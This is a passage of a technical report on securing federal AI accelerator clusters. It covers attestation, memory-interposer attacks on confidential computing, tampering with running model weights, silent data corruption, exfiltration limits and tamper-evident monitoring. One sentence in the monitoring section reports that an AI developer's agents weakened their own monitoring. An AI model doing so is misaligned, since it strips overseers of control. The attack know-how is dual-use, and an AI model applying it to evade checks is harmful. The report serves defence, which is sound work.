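IA-3, the SP 800-53 control for device authentication, does not necessarily prevent this. NIST's discussion of the control mentions identifying devices by network address, which software can change. The stricter SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, applies IA-3 to every accelerator in the area that holds the weights and requires accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without trusting either host.

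Two accelerators could verify each other by sending random numbers, returning signed reports, and agreeing on an encryption key. The hosts carrying these messages could block them but not forge them, so the exchange would protect the data without guaranteeing that the job runs.

The number of connections is the main difficulty, and NIST acknowledges that device authentication is hard at large scale. The eight accelerators in one server form 28 pairs, and the 8,192 in the cluster form about 33.6 million, though most jobs use far fewer connections. In a practical design, the verifier could check each accelerator once an hour and issue it a short-lived certificate, so that accelerators do not need to store reference values for one another. The certificate should also name the job, because a genuine accelerator assigned to another tenant should not receive the data.

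An agency that wants this should specify it in the contract and ask for a demonstration between two servers in which the tester controls one host. Encrypted links alone do not meet the requirement if the host decides which accelerators receive the keys.

### What a passing report leaves open

Attestation identifies the code a device has loaded but cannot show that the code is free of flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that a hostile host could alter unencrypted details of the commands sent to an H100, and so might repeat, reorder or drop some of them. An accelerator with this weakness would still pass attestation, because its firmware is exactly what NVIDIA released. A forged report would also pass if it were signed with a key that someone had physically extracted from a chip.

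Attestation also cannot show that a model behaves well. Ruiloba Portilla notes that a provider could replace a model without telling its customers. If the operator also measures the weights, attestation can reveal the replacement by showing whether the server loaded the version the agency tested. It does not show that the tests were adequate, that the model's answers are correct, or that nobody planted a hidden behaviour during training.

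### What an assessor should test

An assessor can hold the agency to these tests only after the agency adds IA-3(4), the device attestation enhancement, to its security plan. Several of the tests come from NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. Each should use a test key that protects nothing.

| Test | Passing result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Start an approved job | The key arrives only after the check succeeds | The verifier's decision and the key-release log |
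| Change the virtual machine's software | No key | A refusal that names the measurement |
| Turn off confidential mode on one accelerator | No key | A refusal that names the accelerator |
| Install older, signed firmware on one accelerator | No key | A refusal that names the version |
| Let the revocation data expire | No key | An error that names the missing data |
| Relay the random number to another server | The first server cannot decrypt the key | Logs from both servers |
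| Disconnect the key service | New jobs do not start | The error and the time of recovery |

The assessor should begin with the tests that ought to fail. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a permissive profile for Trustee that allows all requests. With it, an approved job would receive its key even if nothing had checked the server.

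## Protecting the hardware from people who can touch it

Attestation can show that a server runs approved firmware, but not that nobody has opened its case. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial confidential computing excludes physical attacks from its threat model. A technician can therefore extract secrets from a server that meets its maker's specification. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers tapped a server's memory with equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. The gap had seemed small because earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

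### Four attacks through the memory slots

Each attack uses an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but Intel and AMD left out some protections so that the encryption could cover all of a server's memory. Identical data at the same address produces identical encrypted data, so an observer can recognise repeats. The processor also can't distinguish the latest data from an old copy, because both decrypt correctly. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

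*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) are first-hand accounts of those attacks. Details of the other two attacks come from Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

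| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD-protected virtual machine |
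| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | The memory of a TDX virtual machine; a forged TDX measurement |

The two newer attacks also need control of the host's software. Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEE.fail requires a compromised operating system kernel and takes about three minutes. DDRop needs one brief visit to install the board, and the attacker does the rest in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician, someone who handles the hardware in transit, or an authority that can compel access could install it. The team is also releasing its board designs and attack code, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), so later attackers won't have to repeat the engineering.

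Newer servers are not safer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists only third-generation Xeon processors as affected by WireTap and Battering RAM, but it lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. The DGX B300 servers in the example cluster use Xeon 6 processors.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode gives partial protection. Intel (2025) recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Against DDRop, the mode stops an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine but not from forging the measurement of their own, so a malicious virtual machine could still pass attestation. An operator that uses TDX should turn the mode on, and an assessor should ask for the setting on every host.

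### What a stolen processor key does to accelerator attestation

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work with no protection. They used a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, without extracting a key from an accelerator, and forged the processor's side of the evidence with their stolen Intel key. A false processor report makes the virtual machine's own check of its accelerators worthless, so an agency could send its model weights to an unprotected machine.

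An attacker can also use a stolen key far from the server it came from. If a verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor, its security depends on the worst-guarded affected Xeon anywhere, including one the attacker bought second-hand.

The processor makers do not plan to fix this. Intel said WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of protection it had described in 2021, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to endorse their own machines, describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

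The makers disclosed this limit, and the weaker encryption raised the amount of memory SGX could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. But customers buy confidential computing largely to guard against the people who run the servers, and some of those people can open the racks. The cryptographic guarantee of these systems therefore depends partly on control of the room and the rack. If an agency cannot establish who had access to a server, it has less reason to believe that server's signed reports.

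Intel advises owners to use certificates to identify the platforms they control, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors. The example cluster's key service could check its 2,048 host processors against the inventory, as it does the accelerators, and refuse all others. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere would then be useless, so an attacker would have to reach one of the agency's own servers.

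### Physical measures, from a passing visitor to a hostile state

The operator needs locked racks and blocked ports to protect against a visitor or an ordinary thief. Each rack has a front and a rear door, so the example cluster has 512 doors to lock. The locks should record who opened them, which is impossible with a shared key. Staff should disable or physically block unused USB, display and network ports, because otherwise someone with a keyboard and a USB stick could try to start the server from their own software.

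A technician left alone with a server for a few minutes could open the case and tamper with the hardware. Many servers have a switch that logs when the case is opened. In a stronger design, opening the case also cuts the host's power and erases the keys to its drives. The switch needs its own battery, because a thief could unplug the server before opening it. The design should not erase the identities fused into the accelerators, since the accelerators would be unusable without them. After an authorised repair, the server passes attestation and receives new keys.

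Installing an interposer in one of these servers requires shutting it down, but in a cluster where eight servers fail every day, one more outage would not stand out. Staff should match every outage and opened case to a repair record, and inspect the memory slots before the server returns to work. Spare memory modules need the same custody records as accelerators. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also warned of tampering with modules during manufacture or shipping.

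Two-person access makes it harder for an insider to act alone. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in any area that holds protected systems. Vendors and staff without the highest clearance need a continuous escort, who logs what they do. With two cleared staff present, eight one-hour repairs a day would take 24 person-hours instead of the 8 a vendor's technician would spend alone. The operator can reduce the extra staff time by moving jobs to spare servers and doing the day's repairs in one visit.

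To defend against a hostile state, the SL5 draft adapts Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs rooms that hold especially restricted intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The draft forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and pipes and cables must not leave gaps. Entrances have two interlocking doors, known as a mantrap, to stop one person from following another in. Cables carrying the most sensitive traffic out of the area run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted.

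ICD 705 requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in the open, and within 15 if it is in approved containers. A running server is closer to material in the open. The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, so even a response within 5 minutes could come too late. After any alarm, the operator should take the affected servers out of service until staff have inspected them.

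The draft also requires protection against electromagnetic leakage, known by the code name TEMPEST. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and causes small changes in its power supply, and both can reveal what it is processing. The draft calls for shielded rooms, filtered power, a ban on wireless devices, and shielded racks for the systems that handle the most sensitive models. Each rack in the example cluster gives off 58 kW of heat, so the shielding would need openings that let air or coolant through without letting signals out. Designers should plan for these openings before construction.

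The evidence that electromagnetic leakage threatens AI clusters is thin. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University used a probe close to a small Google Edge TPU to recover a model's structure, though not its weights, from the chip's emissions. Picking out one accelerator's signal from outside a building with thousands of them would be much harder. A civilian agency with a moderate-impact system has better uses for its money than shielding, but an agency that expects a foreign government to target its cluster should include shielding in the design.

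The last measure is tamper protection in the chip itself. An accelerator's memory has no slot for an interposer, but an attacker who got inside the package could read the unencrypted data directly. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection around both the compute cores and the memory. Chips with tamper protection already exist for other uses. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries AMD's November 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant Versal chips for embedded systems. Although these chips are not from a data centre line, buyers can cite them when they ask accelerator makers for the same protection.

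| Measure | SP 800-53 control, and which baseline includes it | Where it is normal | What an assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, logged racks | PE-3(1), high only | Classified sites and many commercial ones | Door logs that name a person |
| Blocked ports | SC-41, neither | Classified sites; varies elsewhere | A test USB device that the server ignores |
| Case sensor with key erasure | PE-3(5), neither | Encryption equipment; rare in servers | A drill on a spare server |
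| Supervised repair | MA-5, both | Classified sites and many commercial ones | The escort's name on each repair record |
| Two-person access | No direct control; the SL5 draft adds it to PE-2(3), neither | The most sensitive classified areas | Two names for every entry |
| Mantraps | PE-3(8), neither | Classified sites and many commercial entrances | A failed attempt to follow someone in |
| ICD 705 construction | No direct equivalent | Sites with restricted intelligence; rare elsewhere | The accreditation decision |
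| Electromagnetic shielding | PE-19(1), neither | Some classified sites; rare elsewhere | Shielding test results |
| Tamper-protected accelerators | SR-9, high only, but it does not specify chips | Not yet normal anywhere | An independent test of the chip |

FAI finds that, outside classified settings, current data-centre standards rarely call for enough protection against leakage. An agency renting commercial space should therefore not expect that protection unless the contract specifies it.

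### Checking that a device is where the inventory lists it

A server can pass every software check even if it is in the wrong building. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used on the web. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none stopped the attack. An operator should therefore run the relay test even if its key-release process ties each report to an encryption key.

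Inside its own building, an operator can confirm a device's location in three steps:

1. The verifier attests each accelerator and compares its identity with the inventory entry for that server.
2. The management switch reports which port the server's BMC is connected to, and software compares that port with the cabling plan.
3. For a random sample, one person turns on the server's locator light through the BMC while another checks that it comes on in the right rack.

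The last step is simple, but it catches mistakes in the cabling plan that the first two would miss.

Over longer distances, the operator can use timing to limit how far away a device could be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the operator sends a device a random number and receives its answer *t* milliseconds later, the device can be at most 300 × *t* / 2 km away, so an answer within 1 millisecond puts it within 150 km. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the real distance is usually shorter. An attacker who relays the question to a distant accelerator adds delay, which can only make the device look farther away.

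Timing an accelerator's signed replies cannot show which rack it is in. To place it within 10 metres, the verifier would have to measure the round trip to within about 67 billionths of a second, and producing a signature takes far longer than that. Every millisecond spent signing adds 150 km to the possible distance. Timing also fails if someone has extracted the accelerator's key, because an impostor near the verifier can then answer in its place.

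### The dispute over location checks

Most of the political interest in chip location comes from export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447, the same month. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled chips to have location verification within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report diverted chips and direct the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, though its text could reappear in a larger act. Because it concerns exports, it would not directly bind a federal data centre in the United States, but manufacturers might put location verification in every chip.

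In December 2025, NVIDIA described optional monitoring software that customers install themselves. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. Agencies can't use such a service on isolated clusters, and some may not want a supplier to know where their accelerators are. An agency can instead run the same kind of check from its own machines.

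Critics fear that a location feature could become a way to shut chips off remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The following month, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, denied that its chips have kill switches or backdoors. He argued against adding them, mainly on the grounds that any built-in way to disable a chip would also be a weakness for attackers to find. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws.

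Supporters reply that a chip's location can be checked without the ability to shut the chip down. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a system in which a chip answers timed questions from trusted servers. The chip needs only to sign a random number, as accelerators already do for attestation. This answers the objection if the system only checks location, but a later law or firmware update could cause chips that fail the check to be shut down.

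The manufacturer signs the firmware, so even without a location feature it could already shut the accelerators off by releasing a version that won't run under certain conditions. The operator's best protection is to control which updates it installs and which outside systems its accelerators can reach. The purchase contract should forbid any function that lets an outside party disable the accelerators, and require the manufacturer to disclose any feature that reports their location. An isolated site should also reject licences that need regular renewal, because one missed renewal could stop all 8,192 accelerators even without an attack.

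## Monitoring the hardware while it runs

An attacker could tamper with an accelerator a minute after it passes its hourly attestation check, and its signed report would not reveal a failing memory chip or a model being copied out over the network. Operators cover these gaps with telemetry, the readings and event records that hardware produces as it works. Most of this data comes from an agent on the host in a conventional server, but the operator of an AI cluster should also collect it from the BMCs, DPUs, switches and power equipment. An intruder who controls the host can falsify its reports.

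### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Source | Suggested sampling | Normal value | Possible attack | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware hashes and settings | Attestation reports, SPDM, BMC | Hourly and after each restart | Exact match with the approved version | Altered or outdated firmware | A spare part with old firmware; settings that reset after a power cut |
| Accelerator error log and memory-error counts | Accelerator driver on the host | Every minute | See the H100 figures below | Deliberately induced memory faults | A worn memory chip |
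| Power and temperature | BMC, rack power meters | Every 10 seconds | At most 14.5 kW per server | An unauthorised job; interference with cooling | A new kind of job; a failed fan |
| Link and network counters | Network cards, switches, DPUs | Every 10 seconds | The job's usual pattern, up to 800 gigabits per second per card | Weights leaving the cluster; a tapped cable | A large checkpoint; a dirty optical connector |
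| BMC events | BMC | As they occur | Every entry matches a repair or change record | A new account, firmware change or remote restart | A repair that nobody recorded |
| Device arrivals and removals | Host, BMC, switch ports | As they occur, with a full comparison daily | 8 accelerators, 8 network cards, 2 DPUs and 10 drives per server | A swapped or added part | An accelerator that stops responding after a fault |

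SP 800-53 leaves sampling rates to the agency, so the rates in the table are only suggestions. Few normal ranges are public, so the operator will have to record its own during the first weeks of ordinary work. The readings need little storage. Twenty readings from each accelerator every 10 seconds would come to 1.4 billion a day in the example cluster, or about 23 GB at 16 bytes each.

Firmware and settings are the easiest signals to judge, because any difference from the approved version is either an approved change or a problem. Engineers call unapproved differences configuration drift. The operator should also check the settings that other protections depend on, such as secure boot, the IOMMU and the BMC's dedicated network port. The approved copy of these settings must be stored where cluster administrators can't edit it, or an intruder with their access could change both the settings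 and the copy.

Error counts are harder to interpret. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) gives early results for the H100 accelerators in Delta AI, a research system. They recorded 112 errors, or one per 4,114 hours of operation. At that rate, the example cluster would log about six errors a day if the figure counts server-hours, or about 48 if it counts accelerator-hours. The study suggests that the rate is low because the system was lightly used, so a busy cluster would probably log more.

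Ten of those errors were double-bit errors, which the memory's error-correcting code can detect but not repair. In five other cases, the accelerator failed to replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, which usually means it has none left. The most common error, XID 136, accounted for 70 of the 112 entries, and NVIDIA's manual had no detailed description of it. An operator who treated every unexplained code as a possible attack would spend most of the time investigating XID 136.

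Combining signals reduces false alarms. Suppose eight servers fail every day and an attacker causes one further failure a year. An alert on every failure would produce about 2,900 false alarms a year for one real attack. If only one ordinary failure in a hundred coincided with an unexplained BMC login, an alert that required both the failure and the login would produce about 29.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a health-check system for several clusters with thousands of GPUs. A program on every server looks for faults without disturbing running jobs, and any failed check stops new jobs from starting on that server. A separate system then restarts the server, cycles its power or hands it to the vendor, and a two-strike rule identifies servers that fail repeatedly. Every repaired server must pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to service. Testing eight servers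 a day for 2.5 hours each would use 160 accelerator-hours, less than 0.1% of the example cluster's capacity.

That system is designed for reliability. For security, an agency that copies it should also have the software save the logs and request a new attestation report before it attempts a repair, because a restart can destroy evidence in memory.

### A demonstration of tampering below the model

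On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published research on how an attacker could change a model's answers without modifying the stored model. The researchers used an NVIDIA platform and altered the weights of a model while it was running. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own announcement, describes the research as a partnership with NVIDIA.

The attack assumes that the intruder already controls what the report calls a "sufficiently privileged component", according to *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026). *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a hardware weakness. However, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host as the easiest target. Its weak points include the operating system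 and graphics drivers.

何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and, in another case, advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Geller also cites the report's warning that a subtle change could lead a model that writes software to weaken its security checks.

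Ordinary tools can miss a change to the model weights in an accelerator's memory because they check the copy on the drive, which still has the correct hash. The firmware may be unchanged too. An endpoint agent may be unreliable because it runs on the host that the attacker controls. Re-attestation may not help either, since the accelerator's report covers its firmware and settings but not the weights in its memory.

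The demonstration shows what an intruder can do after gaining privileged access, but not how easily anyone could gain that access on a well-run federal cluster. It also doesn't show that anyone has used the method in a real attack. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings and that Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA.

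Both companies have a commercial interest. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares firmware with more than 15 million known-good images. Eclypsium joined NVIDIA's Inception programme for start-ups ten months before the demonstration (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA had launched its own security platform about a month earlier. Comparing firmware would not by itself reveal this attack if the intruder entered through the host's operating system and did not change the firmware.

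Confidential computing is the setting that counters the attack most directly, because it stops the host from reaching accelerator memory. Where it is off, the operator can look for altered answers. Suppose the agency also sends a random 1% of requests to a second server and compares the results. After *n* altered answers, the chance that it has caught at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 299 answers. Checking the 128 servers that answer users' questions in this way would use the capacity of about ten accelerators.

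The second server should have different administrators, so that someone with one stolen account cannot alter both. Harmless rounding differences can change a model's wording, so the comparison needs fixed settings and some tolerance. A standard set of test questions would be cheaper, but it could miss a change that affects only one narrow subject.

### Wrong results from faulty chips

Even without an attacker, a faulty chip can change a model's numbers, an error known as silent data corruption. Meta (2022) found that these errors leave no trace in system logs. Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but they don't catch a number that a faulty arithmetic circuit computed incorrectly before it was stored.

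The damage an error does depends on which bit is wrong. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The second error would probably ruin the calculation, so staff would soon notice it, but the first could pass unnoticed. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into training on a single GPU. It found that the effect varies with the bit, the operation and the stage of training, and that a fault in one place can seriously corrupt the training.

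The published fault rates are high enough to matter for a cluster of this size. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bits flipped by events such as cosmic rays. At Meta's rate, about eight of the 8,192 accelerators would be affected. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that at least ten times as many defective chips pass factory tests as the industry intends.

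Large training runs provide another estimate. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, and traced 78% of them to hardware. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 accelerators, so at the same rate of silent corruption per accelerator, the example cluster would have one such interruption about every 18 days. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because these counts leave out undetected errors.

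Servers can be screened in production, by running small calculations with known answers alongside real work, or out of production, by taking the server offline for longer tests. Data Center Knowledge reports that in-production tests at Meta would find 70% of corruptions within 15 days, and that the rest need out-of-production tests. If eight accelerators in the example cluster were faulty, the in-production tests would find five or six of them. Testing every server offline for 2.5 hours each month would find more, and would use about 0.3% of the cluster's capacity.

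Both kinds of test miss some defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which studied servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, explains that many defects corrupt results only under certain conditions or after long stress. *LLM-PRISM* adds that a heavy training job can trigger a defect that factory stress tests missed. The operator should therefore include calculations from its own jobs in the tests.

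### Telling a defect from sabotage

A chip that miscalculates can leave the same evidence as a saboteur who changes a few model weights: a wrong number and an empty error log. Staff who assume a defect may send the server for repair and erase the traces of an attack, but if they assume an attack every time, they will investigate many chips that are only defective.

The best test is to find out what the fault follows:

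1. Save the logs, the attestation report and a copy of the affected results before restarting anything.
2. Repeat the same calculation on a different server, with the same inputs and software.
3. Run other calculations with known answers on the suspect accelerator.
4. Move the accelerator to a clean test server and repeat them there.

A fault that stays with the accelerator when the job moves to another one is probably a hardware defect. If the fault follows the job, the cause is more likely to be software, either a bug or tampering. Faults that begin on several servers soon after the same person logged in should go straight to the incident team. These signs aren't conclusive, because a patient attacker could change only one server to imitate a bad chip, and a real defect may not reappear during the test.

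The pattern of wrong bits may eventually help distinguish tampering from hardware defects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports three million simulator-hours of injecting faults into a detailed model of a data-centre GPU. It describes the patterns that defects produce, including errors in several bits and errors that cluster in groups of threads the GPU runs together. Changes confined to an AI model's weights for one subject would not easily fit these patterns. However, the study was meant to help engineers model faults, and nobody has shown that its results can be used to identify an attacker.

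### Counting traffic instead of reading it

Each server in the example cluster can send 6.4 terabits per second to the others, so the agency would need more than six firewalls per server even if each firewall could inspect 1 terabit per second. If the links between accelerators were encrypted, a firewall without the keys also couldn't read the traffic.

Flow records are a practical replacement for storing all the traffic. A flow record contains the two addresses, the times and the number of bytes, but none of the data. If each accelerator had 100 active connections and its switch wrote a 100-byte record of each one every minute, the cluster would produce about 118 GB of records a day. At full speed, the cluster would carry 819 TB of traffic every second.

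Flow records are more useful here than on an office network because the job scheduler lists the accelerators assigned to each job. Software can use that list to raise an alert whenever accelerators in different jobs exchange data, without having to estimate normal behaviour. Flow records are less effective against an intruder inside the job, whose traffic goes to the expected destinations.

Monitoring software should run on a processor that the host does not control, such as a data processing unit (DPU). Kerravala (2026) writes in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2025. The flaw let software break out of its container, the isolated package in which a job runs. An intruder who reaches the host this way might be able to switch off a monitor there, but would need another attack to reach one on the DPU.

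NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs can run security products from Palo Alto, Check Point and Fortinet, according to Kerravala, and NVIDIA's new platform adds Sentry, a hardware-based watchdog for AI agents. In the example cluster, the DPUs carry only storage and management traffic, so traffic counts for the compute network must come from its switches and network cards.

### Limiting what can leave

Monitoring helps only if someone notices a theft in time, whereas a hard limit on outbound traffic slows the theft regardless. SP 800-53 control SC-7(10) requires an agency to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test that protection. Neither federal baseline includes the control, and it doesn't specify how to prevent the data from leaving. Thiergart and colleagues specify a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the area that holds the model weights.

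The time needed to copy a model out is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth limit. A 2 TB model has 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

| Outbound limit | 2 TB model | 20 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
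| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 44 hours |

One megabit per second is enough for a text service. It carries 125,000 characters per second before encryption and other overheads, which would serve about 5,000 people reading continuously at 25 characters per second. Full inspection also becomes possible again at that rate, because three days of outbound traffic would total about 32 GB.

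The limit fails in several situations:

- **The model is small.** A 20 GB model leaves in under two days even at 1 megabit per second. A thief can also shrink a large model by storing its weights less precisely, so the agency should base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing.
- **The legitimate output is large.** An agency that sends a new 2 TB model to a second site every week needs at least 26 megabits per second, and a thief could use the same allowance to take a model in a week. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model is much larger than the output, and call for other controls where it isn't.
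- **There are several exits.** With 64 exits at 1 megabit per second each, the 2 TB model could leave in less than three days. The limit has to cover their total, including the management network, where a single BMC port runs at 1 gigabit per second.
- **The thief does not need the weights.** Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation, in which an attacker trains a cheaper copy from the model's answers.

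Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing legitimate traffic by combining results inside the protected area and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted drives, which need their own approvals because the limit doesn't apply to them. The draft leaves the exact threshold open. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate-limited gateways, but only as an option for some high-security sites.

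The limit should be in hardware, because an intruder with an administrator's password can change a speed setting on a switch but cannot make a link built for 10 megabits per second carry more. For the example cluster, an agency could put such a link on the 128 servers that answer questions and give the training servers no outside connection. A thief would then need at least 18.5 days to take a 2 TB model, which gives staff a reasonable chance of noticing the extra traffic.

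### Protecting the monitoring itself

An intruder who can edit the readings can use them to hide activity. NVIDIA calls the BMC, which reports much of a server's health, "a potential compromise plane". The operator should therefore take important readings from two places. For example, if a BMC reports that a server is idle while the rack's power meter shows 12 kW, either a sensor has failed or someone is hiding a job.

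Different people should run the cluster and its monitoring, and neither group should be able to change the other's system. Each group needs its own accounts, login system and management tool. AU-9(4), which both baselines include, allows only a small group of privileged users to manage logs. The same separation should apply to software, since [OpenAI] reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring in two cases.

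Logs also need to be tamper-evident. One method is a hash chain, in which each new entry extends a running hash, as measurements do in a TPM register. If an intruder deletes entry 500, the later hashes no longer match the log. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the logging system should send its latest hash to a separate machine every minute. A mismatch with the hash stored there then exposes the deletion. The chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the device sent it. It also cannot restore a deleted entry, so the operator needs a second copy of the log. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper-evident logging of attestation results in particular.

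OMB's 2021 memorandum M-21-31 required civilian agencies to keep most security logs for at least 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. They had to keep full recordings of network traffic for at least 72 hours. An agency should confirm with OMB that these periods are still current. National security systems have their own rules. SP 800-53's retention control, AU-11, is in both baselines but leaves the period to the agency.

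Keeping the example cluster's accelerator readings for 30 months would take about 21 TB of storage. Recording the compute network's traffic at full speed for 72 hours would take about 212 million TB, so the security plan should state which networks the recording rule covers. The plan should also list the accelerator, BMC and DPU logs, because a plan written for ordinary servers may omit them.

Guo and Tomlinson point out that audits usually examine a system at one moment, while an AI data centre changes constantly. An assessor should therefore cause a few harmless events and see whether the monitoring detects them.

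| Test | Passing result | Control, and which baseline includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect an unlisted device to a spare server | An alert names the server and the device | CM-8(3), both |
| Change one BIOS setting on a spare server | An alert names the setting | CM-6(1), high only |
| Send a 100 MB dummy file out through a 1-megabit limit | The transfer takes at least 13 minutes and triggers an alert | SC-7(10), neither |
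| Try to delete a log entry as a cluster administrator | The logging system refuses | AU-9(4), both |
| Alter one entry in a copy of the log | The hash check fails at that entry | AU-9(3), high only |
| Request a BMC log from 29 months ago, or the oldest in a newer cluster | Staff retrieve it from cold storage | AU-11, both |

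## Sharing, repairing and retiring accelerators

Over five years, an accelerator will probably serve many users, receive dozens of updates, and perhaps fail and go back to its maker. Data can leak or altered firmware can get in at each change of user, update or repair. On a conventional server, staff would wipe the drives and reinstall the operating system, but neither step clears the accelerator's own memory or replaces its firmware.

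### Ways to share an accelerator

Small jobs leave much of an accelerator idle, so operators often let several users share one.

| Mode | How it works | Memory | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole device | One user at a time has the entire accelerator | Separate, if the operator clears it between users | A crash affects one user |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware divides the accelerator into as many as seven partitions | Separate, though some supporting circuits stay shared | Separate |
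| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Several programs run at once | One shared pool | One fatal error stops every program |
| Time-slicing | Programs take turns | No isolation | No isolation |

The time-slicing row follows NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for sharing between users because of how errors spread. The limit of seven partitions comes from *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026).

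*An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that the partitions of a multi-instance GPU still share a cache used to translate memory addresses. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* therefore slightly overstates the separation when it describes each partition's memory and compute as "fully separate".

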